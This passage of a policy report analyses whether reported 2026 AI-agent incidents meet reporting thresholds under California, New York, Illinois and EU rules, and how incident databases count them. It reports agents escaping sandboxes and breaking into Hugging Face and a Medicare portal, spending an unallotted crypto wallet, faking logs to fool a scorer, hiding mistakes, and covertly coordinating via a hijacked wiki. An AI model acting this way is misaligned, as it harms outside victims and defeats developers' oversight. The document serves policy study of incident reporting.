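Illinois came third. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers will have to report incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General at the same time, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' announcement of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the safety-framework and audit duties as starting in 2028, which suggests that incident reporting begins in 2027.

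Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as amounting to a national standard, since developers operate in all three states. A shared standard is convenient for companies, but it also means that an incident outside California's definition will be outside New York's and Illinois's too.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count in California

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported this conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Three of the four categories are easy to rule out from the wording of the law.

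The agents took datasets, credentials and code from Hugging Face, and nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights. Even if they had taken weights, California would not have required the model's developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result.

The attack does not fit the catastrophe category because it injured nobody, and there is no sign that replacing credentials and rebuilding servers cost anything close to $1 billion. The loss-of-control category fits better, since hundreds of agents left their sandboxes and attacked a company that OpenAI had never asked them to access. But loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury.

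The remaining category is deception, the only one that does not require anyone to have been harmed. It applies only if all of its conditions hold. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found each condition uncertain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. Later evidence has made some of the conditions look more likely to hold.

One condition is that the model deceived its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's August findings, agents faked parts of their activity logs. This undercuts a reading of the attack that was possible in July, that the agents were simply using every available means to finish a task and hid nothing. But the agents were mostly trying to trick the scoring software, not people, and SB 53 does not settle whether fooling a developer's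 software counts as deceiving the developer. It probably should count, because a scorer that may disqualify cheats is one way a developer monitors its models.

Another condition is that the behavior occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the test was meant to bring out the deception. It is therefore narrower than Mission Local suggests in describing SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. ExploitGym tested hacking, and Arnold and Llerena consider the condition arguably met because OpenAI did not design the test with an attack on a real company in mind.

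The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct was of the relevant type, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but it is less clear that the attack was on a large enough scale. Its cost was limited and nobody was injured, so Arnold and Llerena consider it far from an event that hurts more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

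A reasonable argument on the other side is that the agents had administrator-level access at Hugging Face, from which a great many organisations download models and data. An agent that used this access to tamper with popular downloads could have done damage far beyond the company. Whether that possibility "demonstrates" an increased risk of catastrophe depends on terms the law does not define.

Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but less clear-cut than it sounded. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, still says it is unclear whether the attack met the threshold, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), published by Lost Coast Outpost and originally by the news organisation CalMatters.

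The uncertainty matters because the developer first decides privately whether an incident must be reported. If its lawyers conclude that the incident is not reportable, the company files nothing and the state has nothing to review. In this case, officials could form a view only because both companies had published accounts of the attack. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

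The deception category in California's definition also covers only deception against the developer. The UK AI Security Institute's agent deceived strangers on GitHub, so its deception would not count.

### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences too, but it sets the bar much lower. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these:

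- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough to meet the EU definition of a serious incident, while California's definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law firm points out that the act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined, including "serious harm to property". Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, which might or might not count as such harm. If an agent took personal data, the developer might also have to consider whether the incident breached fundamental rights obligations, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. HSF Kramer wrote shortly after the attack that whether it qualified would depend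 on consequences still under investigation.

Article 55(1)(c) obliges a company whose general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" to keep a record of serious incidents and tell the AI Office about them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

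"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Its deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
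| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day category fits an agent breaking into computers, but the act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that signed the code has a deadline for reporting these breaches, while one that did not sign could argue that a break-in with no serious harm is not a serious incident.

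A second gap in the rules concerns unreleased models. Article 55 applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from OpenAI's unreleased research model, with a small share from a commercial one. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this attack was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be.

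California's SB 53 covers unreleased models, since its definition of a frontier model does not depend on release. Its reporting form also includes a question about whether the model was in internal use. However, almost no incidents meet the law's conditions for reporting. The EU's conditions are more practical, but its rules may miss the unreleased models that did most of the damage in 2026.

#### What the AI Office has done

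Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before going public. If that is right, OpenAI informed the Commission quickly, since it went public only a day after working out that its agents were responsible. The official did not rule out a more formal follow-up.

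At that point the Commission could do little more than ask questions, because its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August 2026. HSF Kramer notes that the EU kept this date when it postponed other parts of the act. The Commission can now require a company to take corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million.

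The first known test of these powers involved a dormant German-language wiki. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took it over and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Commission later said that the company had filed an incident report.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, would not say when the report arrived. TNW treats the timing as the central question because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which rule the report was filed under. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm, so the incident does not clearly fit any of the code's deadlines. Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies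 have to be precise about the measures they plan to take, which suggests that officials are reading the contents. The Commission has not announced any enforcement step.

The wiki case also shows that a rule requiring developers to report incidents works only for incidents they notice. Agents posted in public for two months without OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office catching them, so OpenAI could not have reported it.

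#### High-risk systems under Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. It uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 55, but providers report to the national authority of the country where the incident happened rather than the AI Office. They must usually report within 15 days, or within 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The maximum fine is the same as under Article 55, according to Latham & Watkins.

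None of the 2026 break-ins seems to fall under Article 73, because an agent taking a hacking test is not doing a job that the act lists as high-risk. The rule would matter if an agent built into a hospital or power-grid system did something similar. In Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents*, contributors to the Commission's consultation objected that its draft guidance on Article 73 assumes an incident involves one system failing once. The Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, is a good reason to take that objection seriously.

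### The 2026 incidents against each threshold

The table below applies the definitions to the main incidents. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, so the states column shows how the shared definition would apply. Apart from California's statement on Hugging Face, no regulator has ruled on any of these incidents, and the entries are interpretations of the text.

| Incident | State laws' "critical safety incident" | AI Act's "serious incident" | EU code's five-day category |
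|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | No, according to California; arguable under the deception category | Unclear; depends on harm to property and personal data | Probably, at least for the commercial model |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | No; nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI | Probably not; no serious harm has come to light | The break-in fits, but OpenAI never released the model |
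| Claude's break-ins during hacking exercises | No; nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that Claude deceived Anthropic | Possibly, where Claude deleted a company's records | Probably, for the released models |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | No | Probably not | No; Claude did not break in |

If the Medicare break-in had been reportable, the EU and Californian deadlines would both have fallen at least two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. Counting from that date, the EU code's five days would have ended around 17 August and California's 15 days around 27 August. But the report would have gone to EU or Californian officials, who would then have had to decide to alert the Australian government.

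### Pressure to widen the triggers

#### Scott Wiener and the vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the law is narrow partly because Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

There is a good case that SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report the attack. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Such incidents could include a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The attack fits both descriptions, and neither requires an injury. But a critical harm had to involve mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so OpenAI's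 lawyers could have argued that the attack did not demonstrably make one more likely.

The governor's office answered that Newsom had signed SB 53 and that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow reporting trigger more directly, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

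#### OpenAI's request

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so and had once opposed the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it proposed to define as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and expose the outsider's confidential information.

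SB 53 already covers incidents in internal use, so changing what triggers a report would widen the duty more than extending it to training and evaluation. OpenAI's wording doesn't require injury, deception or a link to a catastrophe. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident. It would probably also cover the Medicare incident, in which the agent retrieved source code and credentials, and the cases in which Claude took credentials or reached live data. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover failed attempts.

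OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would leave out some things a regulator might want to know. The German wiki held no confidential information, as far as anyone has reported. The agents' takeover of Artifactory, the package service inside OpenAI's own network, did not affect a third party until the agents used it to get out. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models getting around internal security, but its definition covers an incident only once somebody else is at risk.

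#### The case for reporting near misses

Arnold and Llerena object that current laws require a developer to establish that a model was deceptive, or that an event points to a catastrophe, before it has to tell the state anything. Often nobody can establish either without an investigation. They would instead base the reporting duty on what could be learned from an incident, considering whether it was unexpected, whether it reveals advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, and whether it exposes a failure of safety or security. They would also treat the theft of a model or a loss of control as a reportable incident, even when no harm follows.

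OpenAI's timeline supports them. If New York's 72-hour rule had been in force and had covered the discovery in early July that agents had taken control of Artifactory, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about 7 July. That was the day it restarted the tests and the day before its agents found another way out.

A reporting duty would more likely have helped inside the company, since an official probably would not have read the report that afternoon and stopped the tests. On-call staff had already let one suspicious run continue in June. When the law requires a company to decide whether such an event is reportable, lawyers and senior managers tend to get involved, and they might have asked why the tests were restarting so soon.

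Near-miss reports would also help other developers, if regulators passed on the lessons. Anthropic found its first break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. An earlier warning about agents escaping from test environments could have led it to look sooner.

Singer and colleagues (2026) give a broader reason in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and relies on the state to check their claims, which works only if evidence reaches the state. They expect incidents in which models gain unauthorised access to become more frequent and more consequential, and they say one of the things California still has to fix is getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

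#### The case against

The most practical objection is that regulators could receive too many reports. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions one account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour across AI companies. Most of these are presumably minor. If each required its own report within 72 hours, officials would struggle to pick out the serious ones. Services Australia was slow to find even a single important email. The objection is strong against a duty to report "any unexpected behaviour", but much weaker against a duty to report when "an agent ran commands on an outsider's server", which would have produced a manageable number of reports in 2026.

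An early incident report may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, as OpenAI's would have done with the flaw in Artifactory, and criminals could exploit it if the report leaked. The report may also contain trade secrets. California and New York therefore exempt reports from public-records requests, but this makes it hard for anyone outside government to judge whether the laws are working. Arnold and Llerena want firm confidentiality rules, along with more freedom for agencies to share what they learn, including with the federal government and allies. They criticise some state laws for limiting agencies' ability to share companies' assessments of their internal models.

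A wider reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. No law required Anthropic to run the search that uncovered its break-ins, and a less careful company has a reason to search less thoroughly if every discovery brings a deadline and a possible fine. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum standard for monitoring, so that failing to look is a violation. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for risk assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that nobody suffers for finding a problem.

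California gave the job of reading the reports to an emergency-management agency, which now needs people who can tell a worrying transcript from a merely odd one. It has begun to hire them, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined. New York's plan to charge large developers for the cost of its office is sensible because the budget can grow with the work.

Much of the disagreement comes from people wanting different things from a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting goals and designs. A state that mainly wants to respond to emergencies needs a few reports quickly, while one that wants to learn how agents fail needs many but can wait for them. Arnold and Llerena's proposals point towards doing both, with a brief notice soon after a severe incident,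 details later, and periodic reports on other incidents.

#### Bills in California and Congress

In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would rewrite much of SB 53. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency. Wiener supports amending the law. The legislature can start work on the bill in January 2027, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

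Lowering the number to one would not have made the Hugging Face attack count as a catastrophe, because it injured nobody. The lower number would make the deception category much easier to meet, because a developer would only have to see an increased risk of a single serious injury. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents as a category, which is a more important change for incidents like those of 2026. How much this adds will depend on the final text's definition of loss of control, a term that Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define.

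Newsom's administration has also sent the legislature dozens of recommendations, some of which resemble parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. He has said he will issue an executive order to speed up the administrative work that new laws would need.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would go further on reporting than any state law in force. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it would set a 72-hour deadline and define a critical safety incident through four triggers, three of which require no harm. If the bill passed, developers might not have to report the same incident twice. California's SB 53 already lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York's law has a similar provision but would still require developers to send the state a copy of the report.

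## Public databases and counts of AI incidents

Regulators keep most developers' incident reports confidential, so the public learns about AI incidents mainly from public databases based on news stories and company announcements. These databases are useful for looking up a particular case, but they cannot show how often AI agents break into computer systems. The totals that OpenAI and California have given for OpenAI's agents cannot show this either.

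| Scheme | Who runs it | How an event gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit | Anyone can submit a report, and a human editor reviews it | Incident numbers had reached at least 1719 in 2026 |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries | Language models pick it out of a news feed | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 |
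| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE, a US non-profit | Anyone can submit an incident | Only trusted contributors receive the data |

### The AI Incident Database

The founders of the AI Incident Database borrowed their idea from cybersecurity, where a programme called CVE gives each publicly known software flaw a single number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for AI, in which each incident has a number and one or more reports. A report is a document about the incident, such as a news story or a company's disclosure.

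Submitting a report to the AI Incident Database does not guarantee a new entry. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to check whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

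A near harm counts only if something outside the AI system prevented the damage, and editors usually leave out cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The UK AI Security Institute's agent offered malicious code to a GitHub project and a human maintainer refused it, so that case would probably count. The failed attempt by OpenAI's agent to fetch files through Artifactory in May probably would not count.

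Editors attach later articles, lawsuits and regulators' findings to the existing incident instead of opening a new one. They can also list a separate event as a "variant" of an earlier incident if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. Many titles contain the word "reportedly" because the editors do not decide whether the allegations are true.

The Hugging Face attack is AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. On 24 November 2026 its main fields read as follows.

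| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation |
| Incident date | 11 July 2026, which the editor inferred from Hugging Face's account |
| Alleged developer | OpenAI, plus two general classes of developer |
| Alleged deployer (the operator) | OpenAI, plus "AI agent system deployers" |
| Allegedly harmed | OpenAI; Hugging Face |
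| Implicated systems | GPT-5.6 Sol; an unidentified pre-release model; ExploitGym; both companies' infrastructure; three general classes of AI system |
| Reports attached | 12 |
| Editor | Daniel Atherton |

The editor's notes add a chronology with details that few news stories carried, such as the nearly one million shortened web links that the agents created for the attack. The entry's description covered the agents' access to test solutions but omitted METR's finding that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The 12 reports attached to the entry did not include METR's. The list of harmed parties left out the Modal customer whose application the agents broke into, although one of the attached reports is about that customer.

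The database has grown quickly from just over 750 incidents in September 2024. Atherton's quarterly roundups list 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2025), 108 for the following three months, and 148 for May to July 2026. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that the database's incidents had 6,173 reports attached by May 2026.

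### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is almost entirely automated. Its definition of an incident is close to the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, except that harm to health, property or the environment need not be serious. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is a "hazard".

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor worked in 2025. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event's label changes if most of the articles' labels differ from it. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles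 and fills in fields such as country, industry and type of harm. The OECD does not independently verify the information.

To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new event, and a language model decides whether any of them match. But the monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, and this happened repeatedly with the Hugging Face attack, which stayed in the news for months. The monitor has at least seven entries that cover it:

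- 21 July: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*
- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*
- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*
- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*
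- 23 August: *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*
- 6 September: *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*

The August 23 entry also includes cases from Meta and Anthropic, and the last entry combines the attack with the takeover of the German wiki. The monitor therefore records the same event more than once and also groups separate events under one entry. By July 2026 the OECD had added a "complementary information" label for news about responses or updates to past incidents, but duplicates still appeared later.

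The coding has problems too. In the first entry, a language model classified the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a contestable legal judgment. According to the summary, no customer data was stolen, but Hugging Face later reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The software writes the summary when it adds the entry, so early mistakes can remain.

The OECD has also published a common reporting framework, a set of fields for collecting incident reports that it intends governments to share and adapt to their own laws. The monitor already uses some of the fields, and in 2025 the OECD was developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. Using the same fields would let regulators combine their reports, which would be difficult under the differently worded reporting duties in California, New York and the EU.

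### MITRE's sharing scheme

MITRE, which also runs CVE, set up an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024 for companies that want to warn each other without publicising their own failures. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. MITRE's partners on the scheme include Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. The form asks about the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected (MITRE, 2024). It uses STIX, a standard format that security teams' software can already read.

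This design suits a company whose AI system has been attacked, but it works less well for the 2026 incidents, in which the AI system was the attacker and the affected organisation often knew nothing about the attack. Because the data is private, the public cannot use it to look up the Hugging Face attack or count incidents.

### What official registers will add

Official registers should include incidents that never reached the press, because developers have to report them, but the public will see little of this information. California's anonymised yearly totals may be very small, because none of the well-known break-ins of 2026 clearly meets the state's reporting threshold. The total for 2026 could well be zero despite those break-ins.

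In the EU, reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these bodies have no mandate to combine the reports or publish them. The researchers also found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required AI-specific incident reports, and no other jurisdiction encouraged voluntary ones. Illinois has since passed its law, and Australia has promised a regulator that would receive notices of cybersecurity incidents. Neither the laws in force nor Australia's plan creates a national register that anyone can search.

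A narrower proposal concerns India, which has no general AI law. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a research paper and not government policy, suggests adding AI incident reporting to the country's telecoms rules instead. McGregor argued at the NIST workshop that governments have their own reason to collect reports of AI failures, because they use so many AI systems themselves. The Medicare case supports this, although there the government was a victim of somebody else's system.

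### 19, 27 or more than 80 OpenAI incidents

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up a page to disclose AI misbehaviour, which listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A month later, California sued the company, alleging that it had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

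The 19 are cases of misalignment that OpenAI chose to write up. Its disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Some of the first six reports involved models hiding mistakes or making up data, which may not affect outsiders, but others involved actions that did. In June an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The same month, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

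The other two numbers are counts of losses of control during testing, a category that only partly overlaps with OpenAI's. The 27 may include cases that OpenAI posted after mid-October or disclosed elsewhere. The "more than 80" comes from the state's complaint, and no court has tested it. If it is right, OpenAI had published at most about a third of the incidents it knew of. That would be a serious criticism of its openness but would not show how often its agents misbehave.

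Deciding what counts as a single incident is difficult. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face attack as one incident, although about 700 agents took part. Another entry covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. An investigator could reasonably count those instances as one incident or as 53.

A rate also needs a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes up three quantities, which amount to a simple product:

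*recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms that somebody records*

If a developer ran twice as many evaluations as last year and detected twice the share of break-ins, its count of break-ins would quadruple even if its models behaved exactly as before.

OpenAI said it had reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, but dividing 80 by that number would not give a meaningful incident rate. Many of those runs presumably could not reach an outside system, and nobody knows how many incidents the review missed. Anthropic's figures are easier to turn into a rate, but the result depends on whether break-ins or runs are counted. Anthropic reported three break-ins in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. One of the three involved four separate runs, so at least six runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then found a fourth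 break-in that its first search had missed.

AISI found out-of-scope actions in ten of its 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. It could calculate this rate because it knew the total number of runs, all of which had internet access. The rate applies only to the models, prompts and simulated networks AISI tested.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest defining the question before counting, by specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. For AI agents, the question could be how many evaluation runs with live internet access each quarter involved an agent entering a system outside its task. OpenAI could probably answer that from its own logs, but outsiders cannot, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate in such cases.

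The same paper shows how much a few entries can change a count. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases. The 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised very large numbers of conversations.

### What the databases miss

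Much of what gets into the databases depends on press coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. In that study, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This could be because OpenAI's products cause more harm, or because more people use them and more journalists write about them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, says that dramatic events get recorded, but harms that build up slowly, such as dependency on a chatbot, often do not.

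A break-in by an AI agent has a good chance of getting into a database once someone discovers it, because it is dramatic. But it may leave nothing for a journalist to see, as with the break-ins by Claude that the victims had not noticed.

Counts also vary widely between databases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) collected 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from the independent repository AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. The three define an incident differently, and the OECD's total includes hazards as well as duplicate entries like those for Hugging Face.

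Editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters in the database as measures of how common a harm is. After reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, compared with 11 in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The Kosovo entries are valuable because the international press had mostly ignored those cases, but they don't show whether Kosovo has an unusual problem.

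Changes in the counts over time are just as hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiar kinds of failure stop making the news and so go unrecorded. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. The OECD has noted something similar in its own data, where incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news.

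Companies' own disclosures have a different bias, because companies that search harder find more incidents, and a developer that never checks its logs will appear to have none. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, and OpenAI typically discovered them months later while reviewing old records. Its agents may have caused more incidents in those months, or its staff may have searched those months most thoroughly. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, so later months should have fewer incidents. If the count does fall, outsiders will not know how much of the fall is due to the block and how much to cases that nobody has found yet.

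Even where the databases are accurate, they contain little that explains why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they mostly hold high-level public information. Finding a cause usually requires the agent's transcripts, its instructions and the sandbox configuration, all of which the operator holds.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

People who want better data on AI often point to aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report near misses. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The US aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for accidental violations they report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

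Deaths per passenger mile in aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which the AI Incident Database attributes to the industry's habit of examining itself. Confidential reporting can only be part of the reason, since better aircraft, training and accident investigation also contributed.

The system would suit some AI incidents well. A *New York Times* story attached to Incident 1604 reports that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about security months before the attack and were ignored. Employees like these know things that journalists and regulators don't, and they could report them through a confidential channel run by a body with no power to punish. Such a channel would most clearly suit sandbox escapes that affect no outsider, which the AI Incident Database tends to leave out and most reporting laws do not cover.

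Reports would be harder to anonymize than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and readers could identify OpenAI from a report about hundreds of agents taking over a package server even with every name removed. Companies also have more to lose. McGregor observes that records of AI accidents are both safety data and potential evidence in product-liability cases, which makes them politically difficult to collect. A state office that can share reports with other agencies, like California's, is a poor substitute for a neutral body like NASA.

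A near-miss scheme would also have to be paired with a duty to warn victims, because reports should not stay confidential once an agent has broken into somebody's system.

Reporting is incomplete even in aviation. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57 per cent of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. In interviews, pilots working in Greece gave fear of blame and career damage as reasons for not reporting smaller incidents. Voluntary reports also tend to increase after accidents, so a rise in reports may reflect greater worry rather than more dangerous flying.

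Aviation accident rates can be calculated because airlines and regulators separately record the number of flights and the distance flown. AI developers have no equivalent duty. A confidential reporting scheme could show how agents escape sandboxes, but measuring how often they do would also require developers to report how many runs they carry out and how many of those have internet access.

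## Who investigates an incident and who audits the developer

Whoever runs an AI agent holds the transcripts of what it did, so the first accounts of the 2026 incidents came mostly from the operators and from outside researchers they chose to let in. None of the governments involved has a permanent body to investigate AI accidents, as accident boards investigate plane crashes. The White House has instead got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Auditors check whether a company's safeguards work, which is a different job from investigating why they failed in a particular incident.

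### Which officials could investigate

The EU comes closest to having an investigator. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model and its source code. The office could use this power after a break-in, but it has no duty to establish the cause or publish its findings. As with the act's reporting rules, it is unclear whether this power covers unreleased models.

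In the US, three federal agencies each have part of the job. The FBI can obtain a company's records through the courts if it suspects a crime, but its aim is to support a prosecution. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, helps victims and warns others about security flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. None has a duty to work out why an agent misbehaved, and none seems to have published findings on the 2026 break-ins.

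The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still confidential in September, when a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to urge the president to release it.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

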